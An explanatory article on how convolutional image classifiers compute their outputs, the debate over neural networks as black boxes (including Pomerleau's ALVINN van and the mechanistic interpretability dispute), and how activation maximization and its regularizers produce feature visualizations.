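# Deep visualization and the black-box problem in convolutional, capsule and other neural networks

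## How an image classifier computes its answer

Deep visualization methods make images from a trained neural network to show what the network has learned. The main method, activation maximization, gradually changes an input image to make the output of a chosen part of the network as high as possible. The resulting image, called a feature visualization, should show what that part responds to. Researchers took up these methods because neural networks have a reputation as black boxes. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

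Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "7". The standard design for them through the 2010s was the convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN computes the label from the picture by repeating multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations a very large number of times.

### Units and layers

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A grayscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a color image has three, for red, green and blue. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore contains 3,072 numbers.

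The basic part of a network is a unit, which turns many numbers into one. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. A lecture slide from Georgia Tech does this for a tiny image of four pixels, with brightnesses 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for the label "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1:

$$0.2 \cdot 56 - 0.5 \cdot 231 + 0.1 \cdot 24 + 2.0 \cdot 2 + 1.1 = -96.8$$

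The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2. For the same four pixels, they give a score of 437.9. This is higher than the score for "cat", so of the two, the classifier's answer is "dog".

A unit inside a network also applies a nonlinear function to its sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which *Multilayer perceptrons*, an EPFL course page, defines as relu(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. With a ReLU, the cat unit above would give 0 and the dog unit would still give 437.9. A unit's output for a particular input is called its activation.

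A network needs this nonlinear step because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Without it, many layers could compute only what a single layer can.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The example network at EPFL has one input, a "hidden" layer of four units ("hidden" means only that it lies between input and output) and one output unit, with thirteen weights and biases in total. AlexNet, a well-known CNN, does the same kind of arithmetic on a larger scale. It has about 650,000 units and 60 million weights and biases, according to *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, a survey of visualization methods by Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018).

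### Filters, channels and pooling

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes every output of the previous layer as an input. If the input is a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each unit has 10,000 weights. A convolutional layer has far fewer weights because it slides one small grid of them, called a filter, over the whole image and uses the same weights at every position. A 5 by 5 filter on the same image has 25 weights.

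*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. The image has three rows of pixels (0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8), and the filter has two rows of weights (0 1 and 2 3). In the upper left corner, the filter covers the pixels 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the weighted sum is 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19. One step to the right, the sum is 25, and the two positions below give 37 and 43. These four sums form a grid called the feature map, which shows how strongly the filter responded at each position.

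The same chapter describes a useful filter with two weights side by side, 1 and −1, which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbor. The test picture is a black vertical band on a white background, with white as 1 and black as 0. The feature map is 1 wherever white turns to black, −1 wherever black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the picture is turned on its side, the map is 0 throughout. This filter detects vertical edges, and a person can work that out from its two weights alone. It is much harder to work out what a filter deep inside a network detects, because its inputs are the outputs of other filters.

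A convolutional layer has many filters, and each filter's feature map is a channel. The filters of the next layer slide over all those channels at once. With each further layer, a single number depends on a larger patch of the original image, called its receptive field. After two layers of 2 by 2 filters, one number depends on all nine pixels of the 3 by 3 image above.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the filters of a trained CNN as typically forming a hierarchy. According to Qin and colleagues, filters in the first layer usually detect edges and colored blobs, while those in higher layers detect general shapes and parts of objects. This account is widely shared, but Qin and colleagues draw it from visualization studies, so it isn't independent evidence that visualization works.

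A CNN often has pooling layers between its convolutional layers to shrink the feature maps. Max pooling typically divides a map into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest number in each block. Global average pooling replaces each whole map by its mean, so the map with 19, 25, 37 and 43 becomes 31. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this as a substitute for the fully connected layers at the end of a CNN. The last convolutional layer then has one map for each class, and the mean of each map goes straight to the final step. Global average pooling has no weights to train, but it loses information about position, since the mean is the same wherever the high values lie in the map.

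A unit gives one number for each input. A channel gives a grid of numbers, but it counts as a unit once an operation such as averaging reduces the grid to one number.

### Class scores and probabilities

The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each class, usually without a ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. These outputs are the class scores. To turn them into probabilities, the network applies a function called softmax. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

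$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

If the scores for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the cat score stays at 2 but the others fall to −1 and −2, the probability of "cat" still rises to 94 percent.

This matters for visualization because searching for the image with the highest *probability* of "cat" may produce one that merely lowers the scores for other classes, such as dog and ship. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized the class score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the images were less distinct.

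### Training, and the gradient

The weights of a CNN start as random numbers, and training adjusts them using a large set of examples that people have labeled correctly. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer is from the right one.

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes cross-entropy on the softmax probabilities as the most common loss for classification, though Qin and colleagues present a squared difference as the usual choice. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Calvin University's *AI/ML Handout* (2026) explains it with a football forecast. A rating system gave the Seahawks a 54.4 percent chance of winning the Super Bowl, and they won, so the loss was about 0.88 bits. If they had lost, it would have been 1.13 bits. A forecast that gave the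 actual winner only a 1 percent chance would have had a loss of 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

To lower the loss, training uses the gradient. A gradient is a list with one entry for each adjustable number, and each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that number goes up slightly. Take the dog score from the four-pixel example. Its gradient with respect to the four weights is 56, 231, 24 and 2, the pixel values themselves: raise the first weight by 0.01 and the score goes up by 0.56. For a network of many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list by working backward from the output. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

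$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

Here $C$ is the loss averaged over training examples, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats. Dive into Deep Learning uses it to learn the edge detector from only the picture of the black band and the correct feature map. The two weights start at random values and after ten steps are about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the hand-made filter's 1 and −1.

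Visualization applies this same calculation to the pixels instead of the weights, which is possible because the dog score depends on both. With the weights held fixed, raising a pixel's value by one changes the dog score by 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 or 0, depending on which of the four pixels is raised. These four numbers are the gradient. Adding them to the image changes its pixels to 57.5, 232.3, 26.1 and 2, and raises the dog score from 437.9 to 446.25. Simonyan and colleagues describe their method as similar to training, except that the optimization changes the input image while the weights stay at their trained values.

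The four-pixel classifier has the same gradient for every image because it is a plain weighted sum, but in a deep network with nonlinearities, the gradient differs from image to image. It is also accurate only for small changes, so anyone using it to raise the class score has to recompute it after every step. Simonyan and colleagues also drew the gradient at a single photograph as a picture, called a saliency map. Its largest entries mark the pixels where a small change would affect the class score most.

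The ReLU causes the other complication. The cat unit's sum was −96.8, so its activation after the ReLU is 0. A small change to any pixel leaves the sum far below zero and the activation at 0. Every entry of the gradient is therefore 0, and the gradient cannot be used to decide how to change the image.

Other types of neural networks also have gradients. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as word fragments or image patches, and recalculates for each input how much every piece should draw on every other, whereas a CNN applies fixed filters to neighboring pixels. A capsule network groups its neurons into capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length represents the presence of an entity and whose direction represents properties such as size or slant, whereas a unit in a CNN outputs a single number.

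### MNIST, AffNIST and ImageNet

Most of the experiments on visualization and on capsules use one of a few public collections of labeled images.

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). Half the digits in each set come from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, and no writer contributed to both sets. The classifier isn't trained on the test digits, so its errors on them show how well it classifies new handwriting.

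MNIST is now an easy test. In LeCun and colleagues' list of results, a classifier that only takes weighted sums of the pixels gets 12.0 percent of the test digits wrong. LeNet-5, an early CNN, gets 0.95 percent wrong, and a committee of 35 CNNs gets only 0.23 percent wrong, or 23 digits out of 10,000. Two good networks differ on a few dozen digits at most, so accuracy figures do little to distinguish their designs.

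MNIST digits are also centered in the image, which makes them easier to classify. The affNIST dataset removes this advantage by varying their position and shape. According to the University of Toronto's *affNIST* page, each digit is placed on a larger canvas of 40 by 40 pixels, then randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees either way, sheared (slanted) by up to 0.2, and stretched or shrunk by up to 20 percent, separately in height and width. It can then be moved to any position that keeps all its ink on the canvas. The dataset has 32 versions of every original, or about two million images for training and validation. Each image comes with a record of the exact transformation applied, so researchers can check whether a network has captured a digit's position or slant as well as its identity. The page mentions research on capsules as one reason for providing that record.

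The name ImageNet refers both to a full database of photographs and to a subset of it used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014. The competition it describes used a subset with 1,000 categories, which from 2012 on had 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Researchers who call a network "trained on ImageNet" usually mean this subset, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

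Each photograph in the subset has one label, which paid online workers checked by vote. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels. The workers were asked to confirm that the labeled object was somewhere in the picture, so a correctly labeled photograph may also show many other things. Of the 1,000 categories, 120 are dog breeds. A network that does well on this dataset has therefore had to learn a great deal about the differences between dogs, which is relevant when ears and muzzles appear in pictures of what its units respond to.

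## What it means to call a neural network a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how one leads to the other. Critics were already calling neural networks black boxes in the early 1990s. Depending on the critic, the complaint is about secrecy, unreadable weights or unexplained outputs.

### Secrecy, unreadable weights and unexplained outputs

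A system can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. A lender, for example, may show applicants their credit scores but not the model that produced them, even if that model is a simple weighted sum that is easy to follow.

A network's weights are unreadable if people can inspect the whole network and still learn nothing from the numbers. A printout of AlexNet's weights, for example, would have no labels such as "ear" or "fur" on its entries.

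An output is unexplained if people can't say why the input produced it, even if they understand some of the network's parts. A researcher may know that one filter detects vertical edges and that a channel tends to respond to fur, but not why the network labeled a particular cat a dog.

These complaints need different remedies. Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and machine learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they work. Disclosure would end the secrecy and teaching would help with the illiteracy, but neither helps with unreadable weights or unexplained outputs, which even experts with the complete network cannot interpret.

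*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes what would make a model transparent. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. AlexNet is far from simulatable, because a person doing one multiplication per second would need nearly two years to use each of its 60 million weights once.

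A person can follow a classifier's arithmetic and still not know the reason for its output, though. The four-pixel classifier from the Georgia Tech slide takes a minute to work through. Its "dog" score of 437.9 comes mostly from the second pixel, which contributes 1.3 · 231 = 300.3, but nobody can say why brightness in that pixel should count in favor of a dog. The classifier is therefore simulatable but not fully decomposable.

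Lipton also considers whether people understand the training algorithm. Researchers can prove that training a linear model settles on a single solution, but they have no such proof for deep networks. This gap in the theory of training would remain even if someone could explain every output of a particular network.

### The van that steered by the grass

A self-driving van from the early 1990s is a good test of these complaints because its builder recorded what went wrong and how he found the cause. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes the system, called ALVINN. The network took a coarse camera image of the road as input, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The networks Pomerleau examined most closely had a hidden layer of only four units. To train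 a network, a person drove for about four minutes while the van's computers paired camera images with the driver's steering and adjusted the weights to reproduce it. Networks trained this way drove at up to 55 miles per hour.

According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. The network had been using the grassy roadside as a guide to the road's direction.

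The thesis explains how this happened. Pomerleau trained each network on less than two miles of road. The highway stretch always had grass to the left, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The triangle grew as the van drifted left, so its size was a good indication of how sharply to turn right. On a bridge, a concrete barrier took the place of the grass.

Pomerleau measured the effect of a similar change. Of 180 test images, 32 showed a guardrail on the left side of the road. The network's average steering error on those 32 was more than twice its average over the whole set. He writes that the network would have left the road and crashed if it had steered by itself along that stretch.

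Secrecy had nothing to do with the failure, since Pomerleau had built the network and could look up every weight. The weights weren't unreadable either. He drew the weights going into each hidden unit as a grid in the shape of the camera image, with white squares for positive weights and black squares for negative ones. The upper corners of the grids contained large weights, while the network largely ignored the center and the bottom of the image. (Scientific American credits the discovery to extensive tests of the network's responses to different images. The thesis, which is much closer to the events, credits the weight diagram.)

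Two further experiments support Pomerleau's reading of the diagram, which alone could have misled him. He first retrained the network on images with random noise in every pixel, a common way to stop a network from relying on accidents of its training data. The steering got worse because the noise hid the thin lane markers but left the large patch of grass visible. He then targeted the suspected cause by adding noise in the form of whole shapes, mostly near the upper corners, which appeared, vanished or changed brightness from one presentation to the next. After this training, the network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the others, and its new weight diagram showed less reliance on the corners.

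The complaint about unexplained outputs does apply to the van, since nobody could say why it swerved. Other parts of the networks remained obscure even after Pomerleau had drawn their weights. One hidden unit had a high activation for roads at many different positions, which told him little about its function. He then varied the position and angle of the road in the input and multiplied the unit's activation by its weights to the output units. This showed that the unit suppressed the wrong steering directions. Its activations alone would not have revealed this, because its function also depended on how the next layer weighted them.

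Pomerleau concluded that neural networks "are not just black boxes". That seems fair for his own networks, because every hidden unit in ALVINN, his driving network, took its inputs straight from the image, so its weights formed a picture. In a deep CNN such as AlexNet, only the first layer takes its inputs straight from the image, and a grid of weights from a later layer doesn't look like anything in the image.

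### The argument against relying on a black box

Critics who call a network a black box usually want to draw a conclusion about using it. Their argument has three premises:

1. People should rely on a decision only if someone can state the reasons for it.
2. A network's weights and activations do not state those reasons.
3. No other available account of the network states them.

If all of these are true, people should not rely on a network's decisions. Each premise has met with a serious objection.

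### Tested reliability in place of reasons

Relying on a model may not require knowing the reasons for its outputs. Lipton points out that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. In the philosophy of medicine, Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses a version of this position, called reliabilism, as a rival to attempts to explain a model's outputs. Similarly, Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that everyone trusts their own brain without any idea how it works.

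A test measures reliability only under the conditions of the test. Lipton describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital records because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less treatment, and the prediction would have become false. A test on more records from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem. Similarly, ALVINN drove well on roads that resembled the stretch it was trained on.

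The comparison with brains has a similar weakness. Lipton argues that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. If it fails on the inputs that people also find hard, people lose little by handing control to it. A supervisor has more to worry about if the model fails where people do not, for example by swerving because the grass has ended, which few drivers would do.

Understanding a neural network helps people decide what to test, but neither understanding nor testing replaces the other. A defender of testing can reasonably answer that Pomerleau should have tested on bridges, since his guardrail images were a test and did expose the failure. But someone has to think of including a bridge, and knowing that the network steers by the corners of the image is a reason to think of it.

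Some decisions require reasons, however low the error rate. According to Scientific American, banks in many countries must by law explain why they refused a loan. Lipton notes that accuracy figures offer little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate by race. Still, the demand for reasons is too strong as a general rule, since a post office that sorts envelopes with a digit classifier may need only a measured error rate. The demand is much harder to reject where conditions can change in untested ways or where someone has a right to contest the result.

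### Circuits

Researchers have also interpreted some weights and activations, which challenges the claim that these contain no reasons. A circuit is a group of units and the weights between them that together carry out a function a person can describe. Work on circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal causal mechanisms.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. In an image classifier, a unit that detects cars uses the output of units that detect wheels and responds when the wheels are below the body. In a language model, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature. The "Texas" feature and "capital" together lead to "Austin". A feature here is often a combination of neurons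 rather than a single one. The Dallas example comes close to what critics say is missing, because it shows intermediate steps between one input and one output.

Such cases are still rare. Amodei writes that researchers have found only a small number of circuits by hand and that a model probably contains millions. Most single neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. To separate these, researchers use auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to look for combinations of neurons with a clearer meaning, known as features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would put the known share at about 3 percent.

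A circuit may also explain less than it seems to. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying a group of neurons that appeared to carry out a particular task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

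Weights can thus yield reasons, but nobody has extracted them for most outputs of a large network. An explanation based on a circuit also depends on the labels given to the circuit's parts. If "wheel detector" misdescribes a unit, the account of the car detector is also wrong.

### Explanations after the fact and interpretable models

Some explanations of a network's outputs don't describe its mechanism. Lipton calls them post-hoc interpretations and includes saliency maps, verbal explanations and comparisons with similar cases. They can still be useful, but they can also be uninformative. Hendrycks and Hiscott report an experiment on guided backpropagation, a way of drawing saliency maps, in which researchers replaced layers of a trained network with random values. The maps barely changed, so they can't explain what the network had learned in those layers.

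*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, recommends using interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences instead of trying to explain black boxes. Simpler models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones on the same task, in which case the opaque model has no advantage. This recommendation does not dispute the premise that there is no account of how the network works, since a replacement model does not explain the original network. Someone could accept the whole argument and lose little by using an interpretable model instead.

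How much people can learn from a model's weights depends on the data. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs are named quantities, such as a person's debt ratio and number of late payments, so each weight can have a meaning. But that meaning depends on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Lipton also denies that linear models, lists of rules or decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a large enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

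Interpretable models lose more accuracy on images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. On MNIST, a classifier that only takes weighted sums of pixels makes more than twelve times as many errors as LeNet-5. That classifier is a very simple substitute, and better interpretable designs may close some of the gap. Still, the gap helps to explain why vision researchers keep trying to understand the networks they have. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

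### The dispute over opening the box

By 2025, researchers disagreed sharply about whether reading circuits would ever extend to whole models. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will work like a medical scan, revealing a wide range of faults in a model. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei's best practical evidence is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and he doesn't claim that they needed the tools to find it.

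Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field has little to show for more than a decade of work. A main example they give is Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In DeepMind's tests, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider feature visualization a disappointment, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things and many of the images are too strange to interpret.

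They also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, the model would not need to be so large. Any short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which matter most for safety.

This argument is persuasive against the hope of a complete description of a model that a person could take in at once, but less so against explanations of single outputs. "The network steers by the grass in the corner" leaves out nearly everything about ALVINN's weights, yet it lets us predict trouble in the unusual case of the bridge. ALVINN was tiny, though, and a large model may not depend so heavily on any one thing.

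The underlying disagreement is about what a trained network contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that networks contain processes a human could grasp. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field should examine its assumptions and concepts as part of its ordinary work. Researchers in the field also present it as unfinished. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), a group that includes members of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, describe its unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

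The critics Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks has worked on this method, and Amodei's company has invested in circuits, so neither side is a neutral judge. If representation engineering works, it could give people more control over a model, for example by making it more honest, without explaining why the model gave a particular answer. Sarkar argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanation may never catch up with complexity, but that this is less of a problem than it seems because models can be useful even when the explanations are wrong.

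### What would exempt an architecture

None of the premises depends on convolution. ALVINN wasn't a CNN, and each of its hidden units had a separate weight for every pixel. Amodei makes the same complaint about language models, which are usually transformers. The weights of a capsule network also come from training, and no one assigns them a meaning beforehand. The same criticism therefore applies to all these architectures, and a new arrangement of units doesn't by itself avoid it.

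An architecture would not be a black box if its parts had fixed meanings that someone had checked. Lipton's example of an intelligible part is a decision tree branch for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The branch means the same thing for every patient, and a nurse can confirm it with a blood pressure cuff. The edge detector with weights 1 and −1 is nearly as clear.

Many units in trained networks have no fixed meaning. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a study of BERT, a language model, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron. With a different set of sentences, the same neuron responded most to something else.

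To check what a part of a network represents, someone has to test it on inputs where the proposed meaning and the alternatives would lead to different responses. Finding examples that fit the proposed meaning is not enough. A picture of a road without grass, for example, can help show whether a part responds to roads or to grass. Parts designed to represent something need testing too. The direction of a capsule's vector is meant to represent properties such as slant, but only experiments can show whether it does so after training. If an architecture passed such tests, a person could trace an output through parts with known meanings, although this would take too long if there were enough parts.

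The units of an ordinary CNN have no intended meaning, so researchers first need a way to propose a meaning. Activation maximization does this with a synthesized image.

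## How activation maximization makes an image from a unit

Activation maximization looks for the image that gives a chosen unit its highest activation. Written as a formula, that image is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is an image, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for that image, and $R(x)$ is the regularizer, a penalty that is large for images that look like noise. "Arg max" means the image that makes the difference largest, as opposed to the largest value itself. That image, $x^*$, is the unit's feature visualization.

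The unit can be a neuron at one position, a channel averaged over all positions, or a class score. Google made its DeepDream pictures by raising all the activations of a layer at once, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019).

### The loop

No formula gives $x^*$ directly for a deep network, so a program approaches it in small steps:

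1. Start from an image of random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Regularize the new image, for example by blurring it slightly.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising or the program reaches a set number of steps.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write steps 3 and 4 as a single update:

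$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the regularizing operation, which replaces the penalty $R(x)$. This form allows more kinds of regularization, because an operation such as blurring doesn't have to correspond to any penalty.

The loop can be followed by hand on an image with two pixels. If a unit has weights 3 and 4 and no bias or ReLU, its activation is $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and its gradient is (3, 4) for every image. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to the first pixel and 0.4 to the second, which raises the activation by 2.5. Without a limit, the pixel values would grow forever.

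Suppose, then, that the length of the image, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, may be at most 1. The loop starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), which has a length of 1.36. Dividing both pixels by 1.36 brings the length back to 1 and gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of about 4.04. The gains then get smaller:

| Steps taken | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
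| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| 5 | (0.70, 0.72) | 4.96 |
| Optimum | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

A penalty can serve the same purpose as the limit. If $R(x) = 2.5(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, raising the first pixel increases the activation at a rate of 3 and the penalty at a rate of $5x_1$. These rates are equal when $x_1 = 0.6$, and the same calculation gives $x_2 = 0.8$ for the second pixel.

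The optimum, (0.6, 0.8), is the unit's weight vector divided by its length, 5. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the method, notes that the best input for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's filter. Pomerleau's weight diagrams of ALVINN's hidden units therefore already showed each unit's best input, up to scale. The loop also produces a picture for units in later layers, whose weights don't form one.

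### Units with several preferred patterns

Some units activate strongly for quite different inputs. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two sums, $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $-4x_2$, again for images of length 1. The first sum reaches its maximum of 5 at (0.6, 0.8), and the second reaches its maximum of 4 at (0, −1).

The pattern that appears depends on where the loop starts. If it starts at (1, 0), the sums are 3 and 0. The larger sum determines the gradient, so the loop ends at (0.6, 0.8). If it starts at (−1, 0), the sums are −3 and 0, the gradient is (0, −4), and the loop ends at (0, −1). Every small step away from there lowers the activation, so the loop never reaches the higher peak.

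Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images for each unit. In networks trained on MNIST digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the method no longer settled on a single result. The researchers suspected that it had worked so well before because the images were simple.

Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that, for CNNs trained on larger photographs, different random starts often produce similar images even when the unit responds to several kinds of photograph. Getting similar images from different starts is therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one preferred pattern.

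In the earlier *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune chose the starting images deliberately. For a class such as "grocery store", they sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten groups according to the activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the center of each group and started the loop from that average. The images for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. The network classified some of the produce images as "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store".

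These pictures show much more of what the unit responds to than one image could. But the averages are made from photographs, so some of the color and layout in the results may come from the photographs rather than the unit.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) get variety without starting from photographs by optimizing several images at once and adding a term to the objective that is higher when the images differ. For one unit of GoogLeNet, a CNN from Google, optimizing a single image produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur.

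The added term sometimes introduces unrelated details because it pushes the images to differ. The images for another GoogLeNet unit showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues take such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right parts of a network to interpret.

### Why the plain loop produces noise

Without a regularizer, the loop usually produces an image that looks like noise but gives the unit a very high activation. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows one such image that CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, classified as a bell pepper, though no person would recognize a pepper in it.

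Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the cause is partly that coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones in photographs. In the first layer of the CNNs they measured, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. The next layer may need larger weights for fine edges to give them a comparable effect. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would change fine patterns more than coarse ones.

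Olah and colleagues point to pooling and to convolutional layers whose filters skip positions as they slide, both of which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Neither group considers its explanation complete.

### What each regularizer adds to the picture

Some regularizers limit the pixel values. Clipping keeps every pixel within a valid range, such as 0 to 255, although Erhan and colleagues got worse images when they kept MNIST pixels between 0 and 1. Decay multiplies every pixel by a number below 1 after each step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating.

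Yosinski and colleagues use clipping in another sense, to clear the background. Almost every pixel has some small effect on the activation, so the loop fills the whole image with patterns. They set to zero either the pixels with the smallest values or those that contribute least to the activation, estimating each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its entry in the gradient. This leaves an outline of the most important regions.

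Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, which removes fine noise but also softens real edges. A median filter uses the middle value of the neighborhood instead. In a row of pixels with values 10, 10, 200, 10 and 10, averaging each pixel with its two neighbors spreads the bright spot over three pixels of about 73. Taking the median of each pixel and its two neighbors gives 10 everywhere, so the spot disappears. The median filter also keeps a straight border between black and white sharp. Images made with a median filter therefore tend to have flat areas with clear outlines and no isolated specks.

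Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels. In its simplest form, it adds up the absolute differences. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty favors smooth areas with few borders. Olah and colleagues note that such methods suppress fine detail along with the noise.

Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. A noise pattern may depend on lining up exactly with the network's filters and pooling blocks, in which case it loses its effect when the image moves. The outline of an ear can still activate the unit after moving a few pixels. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, resized them by up to 5 percent, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels.

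In Fourier parametrization, the loop adjusts wave patterns instead of single pixels. Every image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program scales the waves so that the same step changes a broad one more than a fine one.

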